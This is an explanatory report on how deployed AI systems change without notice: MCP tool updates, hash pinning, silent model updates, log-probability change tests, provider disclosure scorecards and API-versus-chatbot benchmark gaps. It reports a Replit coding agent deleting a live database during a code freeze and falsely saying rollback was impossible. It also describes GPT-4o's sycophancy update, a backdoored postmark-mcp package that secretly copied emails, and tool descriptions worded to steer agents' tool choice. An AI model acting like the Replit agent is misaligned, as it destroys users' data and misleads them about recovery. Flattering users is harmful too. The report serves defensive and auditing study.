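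Before the harness can run a tool for the model, it has to put a description of the tool into the model's input, with the tool's name, its purpose and a schema listing the arguments it accepts. The model can then output a structured call instead of a reply, for example "get_weather" with the location "New York". The harness runs the tool and adds the result, such as "72°F, partly cloudy", to the model's next input.

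The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common format for connecting agents to tools. Programs called servers list the tools they offer, and the agent's software, the client, calls those tools. Developers now download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

A record could fix a tool's description D, its code C or its permissions P, meaning what the surrounding system allows the code to do. They matter at different points:

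a = f_θ(T(s, D, h, m))

(u, e) = C(a), as far as P allows

The model computes the call a from an input that includes D. The code then returns a result u to the model and causes effects e outside the conversation, such as a sent email.

Suppose the bank's developers change the balance lookup so that it includes the overdraft limit. The model makes the same call, gets 800 where it used to get 300, and tells the customer that there is 800 in the account. The tool's description, the permissions and the model's weights are all unchanged.

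Changes to a tool's code can also help. *AT-AT* (2026), a paper on improving tools automatically, describes an agent that had to switch on roaming for one of a customer's phone lines. When the researchers' system could rewrite only the tool descriptions, the agent asked the customer to identify the line and then looked up two lines separately. When the system could also add a tool that finds a line by its phone number, the agent switched on roaming immediately after the lookup. The agent completed the task both times, but its conversation with the customer differed.

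### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark delivers emails for other companies' software. On September 15, 2025, a developer published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public site for sharing JavaScript code. The package let AI agents send emails through Postmark. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to September 17, added a line of code that sent a blind copy of outgoing emails to an outside address. Koi, a security company, discovered the line and contacted the developer, who didn't answer but deleted the package. Postmark said it had no involvement and had not published an MCP server on npm before the incident.

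Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reproduces the code of version 1.0.18. The parameter descriptions that the model received don't mention a blind copy. Neither does the result, which confirms that the email was sent and gives its identifier, recipient and subject. In the notation above, the new line changed e and left D and u as they were. Nobody could have found the theft by reading the agent's conversations, and using a different model would have made no difference. Clients couldn't have detected the change from the version number either, because release 1.0.18 still reported its version to them as 1.0.0.

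In the code Snyk published, only one of the package's two functions for sending email adds the blind copy. Messages built from Postmark templates therefore went out without it, although Koi reports that the package copied every email.

The package probably reached fewer people than the first reports implied. Koi reported 1,500 downloads "every single week" and guessed that 300 organizations were using the package and leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But the package was on npm for only about ten days, and The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total. Many of those may have been automated. Tenable's *Download pumping* explains that mirrors and analysis bots download each new version of an npm package, and this developer went from version 1.0.0 to 1.0.18 in about two days. Nobody has published a count of the stolen emails.

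The same dates show that the clean versions were available for two days and the malicious ones for about a week, so most victims probably never had a clean version. This weakens the usual lesson drawn from the incident, that users can come to trust a tool over months before it becomes malicious.

### The Replit agent and the shared database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, Jason Lemkin's community for software founders. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the code. SaaStr said it lost 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and that the agent had failed to follow eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data.

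Unlike in the postmark-mcp case, no tool had changed. The database software carried out the agent's commands as given. The problem was that the app used one database for both development and live data, and the agent could write to it. A hash of the tool's code would have been the same on the day of the deletion as the day before. A list of permissions would have been much more useful, because SaaStr writes that it had never imagined the two databases were the same one.

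Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", The Stack reports. Replit also improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to the rollback documentation, and planned a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making any. None of these changes required retraining a model. The weights were part of the cause, since a model that followed instructions more reliably might not have deleted the data. But a better model only makes such a deletion less likely, whereas removing the agent's write access prevents it.

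The separation is not quite complete. Replit's *Production Databases* states that the agent "is not able to modify the production database". It also says that changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database, including deleted columns and tables, carry over to the live one when the user publishes. An agent could therefore still destroy live data if the user publishes such a change. Replit offers a preview and a way to restore the live database to an earlier moment, which should catch most such mistakes.

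A permission that the system enforces is different from a tool's own statement about what it does. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server mark a tool as read-only, but this is only a hint. MCP's maintainers (2026) explain in a blog post that the server can delete files anyway, so guarantees have to come from network controls or a sandbox, which confines what a program can reach.

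Even enforced permissions must restrict the right thing. A limit on who could receive the emails, enforced outside the tool, would have stopped the postmark-mcp theft. A firewall that let the tool contact only Postmark would not have stopped it, because the tool passed the extra address to Postmark, whose servers delivered the copy. Snyk's advice to block the outside domain would have done little for the same reason.

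### Pinning a tool by its hash

A user pins a tool by storing its hash when approving it, and the client then won't run anything with a different hash. This works well for a tool installed on the user's own computer. If someone had approved and pinned postmark-mcp 1.0.15, version 1.0.16 would not have run without a new approval. But someone who first installed the package on September 20 would have pinned the malicious version, and it would have passed the hash check every day.

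The hash has to cover everything that runs. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a server that loads its main code from another website each time it starts. An attacker can change the code on that website without changing the installed package or its hash. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) proposes a fuller record, a manifest signed by the tool's operator. The manifest contains hashes of the description, the program and the configuration, and identifies the feature flags, the access policy and the versions of any other services the tool depends on.

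Pinning fails when the tool runs on someone else's server. The client sends a call over the network and gets back a result, but it never has the code to hash. The server could send a hash of its code with each result, but it could keep sending the old hash after the code changes. Model Context Protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), lists seven fields in a tool's definition, and none of them is a version number or a hash of the code.

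| Part of the tool | Installed on the user's computer | Run on someone else's server |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Client can hash it | Client can hash what the server sends |
| Code | Client can hash the package and everything it loads | Client can't check it without an attestation |
| Permissions | User can inspect and limit them | User can limit the access granted to the server, but not what the server does with the data |

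*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 370 (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan calls this the nearest visible equivalent of a trusted server turning hostile. Most of the moves may well be harmless, since companies often change hosting providers, but the protocol doesn't alert existing users. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it can't show whether a tool's description changed, let alone its code.

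Pinning also takes up users' attention. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, collected 604 releases of 39 MCP servers and counted how often different rules would require a user to reapprove an existing tool. A rule that pins schemas and descriptions would require 2,004 reapprovals. For the third-party servers in the sample, this is about eight requests per update (1,895 requests over 228 updates). A client could combine them in one dialog, but users who see such dialogs every few days will probably stop reading them.

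This rule pins only a tool's definition. When Ameur and colleagues changed a server's behavior but not its schema, the change got past every rule they tried, including pinning. The change to postmark-mcp was of this kind. Pinning the package's code would have caught it, but nobody can pin a remote server's code this way.

### Are tools just ordinary software?

A software security specialist might reply that none of this is new. Companies have long guarded against malicious updates to third-party code with signed releases, component inventories, public lists of malicious packages, and lock files that fix exact versions. On this view, a provenance record for AI systems should refer to those practices and not cover tools itself.

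Both incidents mostly support this view. Snyk describes postmark-mcp as a backdoor in code, not an attack that exploited anything specific to AI. Checking whether Postmark had published the package would have exposed it before anyone installed it, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, was online by September 26. The rule that development should be kept away from live data is also much older than coding agents. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that a signature on a tool does not guarantee anything about what the code does with data. A signature on a quantized file has much the same limit, but so does a signature on a spreadsheet program.

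A tool update that keeps every old call working can still change what an agent does, because a model decides how to use a tool from its description. When an ordinary program calls a tool, a new option has no effect until a programmer rewrites the program to use it. A model receives the new description with its next request and can use the new option then. Ameur and colleagues found an example in Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.34 accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also accepted a choice of shell, the program that interprets the command. All the old calls still worked, so the update was compatible by the usual test. But a user who had approved certain commands, assuming that a particular shell would interpret them, no longer had a reliable limit on what could run.

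Of the 580 compatible schema changes in their sample, 412 allowed some new input. The researchers judged that at least 76 added or widened an argument that controls what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. A few servers account for most of these, so the share in MCP as a whole could be quite different. The researchers surveyed eight clients and security scanners and saw none ask for a new approval in such cases, though they couldn't determine what two of them do.

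Rewording a tool's description can change how often an agent calls it, even when the schema stays the same. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) had models choose between identical tools with different descriptions. Adding a sentence that called one tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and recommended using it whenever possible made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it more than seven times as often. Newer models may be harder to sway. Still, if an update added only that sentence, a code reviewer would probably treat it as documentation and approve it.

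*ETDI* (2025), an early proposal to extend MCP, would require providers to sign each version of a tool's definition and clients to ask for approval again when it changes. Clients could detect changes to descriptions, even those from remote servers, because they receive the full text. They could not detect changes to remote code if the provider kept the old definition. Ameur and colleagues propose a less demanding rule, under which clients ask for approval only when a schema allows something new. This would have led to 645 requests, compared with 1,197 for pinning schemas alone. But the rule ignores changes to the wording, and in about 800 cases in their sample the description changed while the schema didn't.

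Tool descriptions reach the model in the same input as the system prompt and can influence it in much the same way. A commitment to the final instructions the harness assembles would have shown the eleven lines added to Grok's prompt. That commitment should therefore include the tool descriptions too.

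## Silent updates: what outsiders can detect and what providers disclose

A user can't pin the version of a tool that runs on someone else's server, because the client never receives the code. Most people who use language models are in the same position. They send a provider text and a model name, and get text back. The provider decides which weights the name refers to and can change them without changing the name.

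### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot identifier names one fixed version of a model. An alias names whichever version the provider currently points it to. In effect, the provider keeps a table A. When a request for the name m arrives at time t, the server looks up

i = A(m, t)

and answers with the weights θ_i. For a snapshot identifier, i never changes. For an alias, it changes whenever the provider edits the table.

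Aliases let developers get improvements without editing any code, and they keep products working when the provider retires an old version. But nobody can reliably tell an alias from a snapshot by its name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 as a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias. Yet claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot even though it has no date, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with that generation. In Google's cloud documentation, gemini-2.5-pro is an alias for a stable version that is also called gemini-2.5-pro. Elsewhere, Google says its stable models "usually don't change".

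Some providers often change which model an alias points to. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A developer who tested a product on it in the first month and never changed the code would have shipped ten different systems.

Even a true snapshot identifier guarantees little more than unchanged weights. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. It expects these changes to cause only occasional, minor differences in behavior. That is probably right for most updates, but not for the biology classifier that Anthropic retrained without changing Fable 5's name.

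### A dated name that Google redirected

On May 6, 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many developers were using the previous one under a dated name, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, and took the date to mean that the model would not change. Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), mentioned near the end that the March name now pointed to the May version, so "no action is required".

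Some developers disagreed. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer cited a public test of how well models recall long works of fiction. The March model had scored 90% at 120,000 tokens. After the redirect, the March and May preview names produced nearly identical, lower scores, while an experimental March endpoint that Google had not redirected still produced the high score. Others reported slower replies and failures in their own tests. Satisfied users rarely post in such threads, and Kilpatrick reported better coding and fewer errors when the model called functions. Both sides may well be right, since an update can improve how a model builds web pages while weakening its recall of long fiction.

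The developers called the redirect silent, but it does not meet Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update, which is a change in behavior without a disclosure that ties it to a named version and a date. The announcement gave both. The API also returned the name of the model that had answered. A user in the same forum thread requested the March model and posted the response, where the "modelVersion" field named the May one. This user had spent hours looking for the fault in their own code. Another developer was still requesting the March model when they received an email about the retirement of the May version, and learned of the redirect only from a reply to *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*.

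So a provider can satisfy the definition and still leave its customers uninformed. If Google had retired the March name instead, every request for it would have failed. Every developer would have noticed at once, but their products would have broken. Google could also have kept both models available, as it did on its other service, Vertex AI. Forum users established this by sending identical requests to the dated endpoints there, with a fixed random seed and the temperature at zero, and comparing the text, token counts and probabilities. The March and May names gave clearly different outputs. So for a while, the March name led to the March model through one Google service and to the May model through the other. According to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, Google later redirected the May name as well, to gemini-2.5-pro.

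### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users had even less information, because the menu listed "GPT-4o" without a date. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had made five major updates to that model since its launch in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes a base model's behavior.

The update that OpenAI completed on April 25, 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the signals simply add up, a reply y gets the reward

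r(y) = w_1 r_1(y) + w_2 r_2(y) + …

where the factors w set each signal's influence. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the combined score is 0.8 times the primary signal plus 0.2 times the ratings, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If the factors are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Neither signal has changed, and both could look sensible when tested alone.

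OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it based on the evaluations and user tests. None of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the launch was a mistake. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

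OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not, along with their known limitations.

### What the lineage record would have to add

OpenAI's April update belongs in a weight-lineage record because new post-training changes the weights, unlike an edit to a system prompt. If OpenAI had kept such a record, the update would have added a link from c_n to c_(n+1), provided that OpenAI extended the record at every update, including those it considered too small to announce.

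Users would also have to know which entry described the model they were using. In the rollback, OpenAI went back to the old weights without training anything, so the record would have gained no entry, and its newest one would still have described the sycophantic model that OpenAI had just withdrawn. Anyone who assumed that the newest entry described the model in service would have been wrong until the next update.

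OpenAI would therefore have needed a second, dated list of which checkpoint each name pointed to. Even this list would not always have shown which version a user had. A few users had the new weights before the launch as part of a test, and both versions were presumably in service during the rollout and the rollback. An identifier in every reply, like the field in Google's API, would be more precise, though users would have to trust the provider to fill it in correctly. A list of checkpoints would also not show that, from Sunday night until the rollback reached them, users had the new weights with a newly edited system prompt.

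### A one-token test for changes

Outsiders can test for unannounced updates themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that sends a model the letter "x" and asks for a single token in reply.

Some APIs return the chosen token along with the logarithms of the highest token probabilities, between 5 and 20 of them in the study. These logarithms contain much more information than the chosen token. If a small change to the weights lowers a token's probability from 0.61 to 0.55, the model will usually still choose that token, but the logarithm falls from −0.49 to −0.60.

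Unfortunately the numbers also vary when nothing has changed. Servers process many users' requests together, and the composition of each batch slightly affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also reach different chips. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat every reply as a sample from a distribution and compare averages. They take N replies from each of two periods and compute the mean log probability of each token i, giving ā_i for the first period and b̄_i for the second. The test statistic is the average distance between them over all n tokens that appeared:

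S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

If a reply doesn't list one of the tokens, the lowest value in that reply stands in for it. Suppose three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5 last week and −0.6, −1.2 and −2.7 this week. Then S = (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2.

Whether 0.2 is large depends on how noisy the endpoint is. The researchers pool the 2N replies, split them at random into two groups of N, compute S again and repeat this many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.2 or more, chance is a poor explanation, and the test indicates a change with p = 0.003.

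They tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models, made by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They measured each test by the probability that it gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The one-token test reached 0.915, a test based on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and one that compares longer replies to 25 prompts reached 0.670. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so the one-token test may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, but it is much cheaper. Running it hourly for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer replies.

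The test could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA updates were harder for every method to detect because they change the weights much less. After one step on the smallest model, the LoRA update was about 3,000 times smaller than the ordinary one. Akgül and colleagues' protocol can prove LoRA training, so a provider could most easily prove the updates that outsiders are most likely to miss.

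### 189 endpoints, 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million replies. Each hour, they compared each endpoint's latest 24 replies with the previous 24.

A conventional 5% threshold, applied every hour for a year, would produce about 438 false alarms on an endpoint that never changed (0.05 × 8,760). The researchers instead counted a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded 1.0. A difference of 1.0 in log probability means a token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely, so this rule catches only large shifts.

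It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model, so there were probably closer to 35 separate events.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, even though anyone can download such a model and check that the file stays the same. The raw count exaggerates the contrast with closed models, because most of the endpoints served open ones. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.27 a year for each endpoint. The other seven providers, which mainly serve open models, had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.08, roughly four times the rate. Hosting companies compete on price and speed with the same weights, which gives them a reason to keep adjusting the software and the precision, though the data can't confirm that they did.

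OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. Because the threshold was so strict, this result rules out large shifts in the first token but not small ones. The laboratory tests detected a single step of fine-tuning, but that sensitivity doesn't apply to these results.

In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't answer. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

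### What the test can't tell

A high value of S shows that something affecting the output has changed, but not what. The provider may have fine-tuned the model, quantized it, added a line to a hidden system prompt, updated its software or moved to different chips. Usually nothing indicates the cause, but in one case on the provider Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, whatever its cause, because it can spoil the reproducibility of research. That is right for reproducibility, but someone who wants to know whether last year's safety tests still apply also needs the cause, because new chips and new post-training call for very different amounts of retesting.

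The test also detects only changes that affect the response to the letter "x". A changed system prompt should show up, because it precedes every message. The test would miss a stricter biology classifier or an adapter applied only to flagged requests, which Anthropic's hidden safeguard for Fable 5 might have used. It would also miss a shorter limit on replies, which takes effect long after the first token. A dishonest provider could recognize the test and return stored answers, although Chauvin and colleagues expect that this would create inconsistencies elsewhere and badly damage the provider's reputation if anyone found out.

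Another obstacle is that most APIs don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which makes the test more expensive there.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for log probabilities. Their method looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If the model's raw scores for them are z_1 and z_2 and the temperature is T, then

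p_1 / p_2 = e^((z_1 − z_2)/T)

When two tokens are exactly tied, each appears half the time. If a tiny change to the model separates their scores by 0.01 and the temperature is 0.001, the ratio of their probabilities becomes e^10, or about 22,000, and one token almost never appears. To find prompts that produce such ties, the researchers sent many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that got more than one answer. They found at least one on about three quarters of 131 endpoints.

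In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many weights. The old name gave the model's family, size and version number, and all three were now wrong. The new test has the same main limitation as the old one, which is that a broken tie doesn't show what caused the change.

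### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall examine what providers disclose. They sort changes to a deployed system into three layers. The model layer covers changes to the weights through further training, distillation or quantization. The system layer covers system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tool access, routing, tokenizers and limits on computation. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, and switches from one model to another during a session. A weight-lineage record covers only the model layer.

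Their scorecard has 29 questions for companies that serve their own models, covering topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. They applied it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with an average of 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. Cohere and AI21 were scored out of 35 because the questions about chatbots didn't apply to them, and Cohere had the highest percentage, narrowly ahead of OpenAI. One person scored the companies and a co-author checked the evidence. Scores could plausibly be off by a point or two, so the individual answers are more informative than the ranking.

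| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to pin a snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Terms of service that permit outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot available through the API | 1 of 9 |
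| A way to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

Providers publish a good deal about safety, but an outsider can't connect it to the system that answers a request. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how these names correspond. The problem is worse for chatbots, as none of the seven companies to which the question applied disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using.

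The zero in the table depends on a strict reading of the criterion, which is whether an outsider can use public information to match a model in the API to its published evaluation. For Claude Opus 4.7, that seems possible for someone who trusts Anthropic, because the model's identifier stands for one snapshot and the system card states that the evaluations used the final released one. (Some of the card's figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions.) Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit because nobody outside Anthropic can verify that the served weights, system prompt and classifiers are the ones it tested. Their conclusion is correct, but the zero doesn't distinguish Anthropic from companies that don't name their snapshots, whose documents are less useful to a reader willing to trust the provider.

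They also scored seven companies that host other developers' models, on four separate questions. Amazon's Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate each got three points, and Fireworks AI got two. Together AI was the only one to disclose the numerical precision of each model it served. Groq served the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, without stating the precision. Since Together AI publishes this, the others presumably could too.

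Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link they found, and write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served model is identical bit for bit. That claim is too strong because, as with a tool on a remote server, the user sees the hash that the company reports, not the file that its machines have loaded. The hash does prevent unintentional confusion about versions, and that would have been enough to save Google's developers from having to investigate.

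Outside testing could fill some of these gaps, but six of the nine providers restrict it. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI prohibit certain competing uses, which might include benchmarking. An academic who sends the letter "x" every hour is unlikely to count as a competitor, and the risk of a lawsuit is probably small, but a provider can still close the account. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for benchmarking done in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

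### Three triggers for disclosure

Laws and voluntary frameworks often require providers to act after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either term. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers instead, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
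| Drift | A measurable shift in replies to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to system prompts, classifiers, retrieval systems, routing, tool access, computation limits or tokenizers | Log and disclose the change within a set time |

The capability trigger would probably have missed the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's benchmarks looked good, and a model can become more flattering without changing how often it refuses requests. A test for sycophancy would have caught the problem, but OpenAI added one only afterwards. Google's redirect would more likely have set off the trigger, because Google reported gains in coding. Google might have met the resulting disclosure duty with the updated model card it published at release, but developers would still have lost the model they had tested.

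The trigger could also discourage useful repairs. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology classifier, it flagged fewer harmless questions, which might count as a significant change in refusals and so require the full set of evaluations again. A loosened biology filter needs retesting, but repeating every evaluation of the model, including those for coding and honesty, would be wasteful. A provider might leave an overcautious filter in place to avoid that work. A duty to retest only the affected area would work better.

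The drift trigger suits the GPT-4o case much better. A model that has become more flattering will word its answers to thousands of ordinary questions differently, and comparing the old and new answers should detect this even if nobody has thought of testing for flattery. Outsiders can run such comparisons wherever an API gives them access to the same system, so the trigger doesn't depend entirely on the provider's honesty. But the threshold is hard to set. If regulators used the one-token test at full sensitivity, new chips or a software update could set off the trigger constantly, and if they set the threshold as high as Chauvin and colleagues did in the field, small but harmful changes could pass. Abraham and Bucknall don't settle where to set it. They also acknowledge that providers might tune their systems to the fixed prompts, and suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some of them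 secret.

The component trigger needs no threshold because any change to a listed part counts, but the list doesn't include the weights. Under this trigger alone, OpenAI would have had to disclose its Sunday night edit to the system prompt, made to contain the damage, but not the training that caused the damage. Perhaps Abraham and Bucknall meant to leave weights to the other two triggers. But those apply only to changes that someone has measured, and the April update passed OpenAI's tests. Adding the weights to the list, including quantized copies, would close this gap with little effort, since a provider always knows when it has replaced a model file.

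Other entries are too narrow or too vague. "Tool access" would cover a decision to let a model send emails, but not the line of code that made postmark-mcp copy them to a stranger. The harness is not listed, so the Claude Code bug that discarded old reasoning would not have counted. It is also unclear whether adding a document counts as a change to a retrieval system. If it does, an operator that updates its corpus every hour would have to publish 24 notices a day, and a public list of dated Merkle roots would be more sensible.

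A provider can log only the changes it knows about, so a log would have been little help while Grok's eleven obsolete lines were live. The log and the outside tests could support each other. If S jumps on a Tuesday and the log records a new system prompt that day, the prompt is the likely cause. If the log has no entry for that day, the provider has either left something out, changed something it doesn't know about, or altered its chips or serving software, which aren't on the list either.

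## How far results on the bare model carry over to the product

A deployed system can behave differently from the one researchers tested, even if neither ever changes. Researchers run most benchmarks through an API because a program can send thousands of questions that way. Most people use a chatbot in a browser or an app, where the provider adds its own system prompt, classifiers, tools and routing.

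A weight-lineage record covers most of what a user needs to know if the weights account for nearly all of a product's behavior. If they account for little, a test of the bare model is weak evidence about the product. Three experiments from 2026 investigate how much the weights matter by keeping them fixed, as far as outsiders can, and changing what surrounds them.

### Seven chatbots and their API models

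For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical questions to seven chatbots and to the closest matching API models between March and May 2026. The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. The questions came from nine benchmarks, six on general knowledge and reasoning and three on social bias, expert knowledge and sycophancy. Because testing through a browser is slow, the researchers used a condensed set of 858 of the 28,659 questions in the six general benchmarks.

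The sycophancy test, AITA, uses posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It pairs each post with a rewritten version in which the poster is in the wrong. A chatbot fails if it sides with the poster both times.

The researchers took several steps to keep everything else equal between the chatbot and the API. They turned off memory, chat history and tools, opened a fresh browser profile for each trial and a new chat for each question, and used the same subscription for all of a provider's accounts. They submitted each question to both within seconds, so that an update between the two was unlikely. They couldn't switch off Gemini's web search, so they asked both versions not to search. They stripped the formatting from the chatbots' replies, scored both sets of replies with the same program, and ran everything five times.

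The API models scored 3.4 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did better through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | API (%) | Chatbot (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 98.7 | 97.0 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | Completing everyday scenes | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.75 |
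| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7 | 93.2 | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0 | 89.1 | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 93.8 | 88.5 | 0.50 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 93.3 | 91.1 | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert knowledge | 49.9 | 46.0 | 0.96 |
| AITA | Resisting sycophancy | 79.1 | 67.2 | 0.50 |

The sycophancy test raises the average gap considerably; without it, the mean is about 2.3 points. It also produced the largest single gap, 28.4 points, with Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the chatbot. A few scores were higher in the chatbot. GPT 5.3 Instant, for example, did slightly better in ChatGPT on the bias and sycophancy tests.

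The last column shows how well the API scores predict which chatbot is best. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems by API score and again by chatbot score, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the change in a system's rank and n is 7. Identical rankings give ρ = 1, and unrelated rankings give a ρ of about 0. On AA-Omniscience, only Gemini 3 Flash Fast and GPT 5.4 Thinking swapped places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/336 ≈ 0.96. The average ρ over the nine benchmarks was only 0.52.

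Much of this reshuffling happened among systems that were nearly tied. The best and worst API scores on the condensed MMLU differed by only about three of its 96 questions, so a few changed answers could reorder the whole list. AITA is better evidence that rankings don't carry over, because its API scores ranged more widely, from 67.6% to 86.6%. GPT 5.3 Instant ranked last on it through the API but third in the browser.

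The researchers liken these gaps to "downgrading a full model version". GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 5.0 points lower in ChatGPT than through the API, and the average absolute difference between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant, both tested through the API, was 4.5 points. The sizes are similar, but "downgrading" is a poor description because the newer Instant version scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks.

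### Could the system prompt explain the gap?

The chatbots' hidden system prompts are an obvious suspect. Wang and colleagues took publicly circulated copies of the prompts for five of the systems and added them to the API requests. They report that the average accuracy gap, again ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. (The gaps they list for the 45 pairs of system and benchmark average 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, so the published averages presumably come from a different calculation. Either way, the prompts did not close the gap.)

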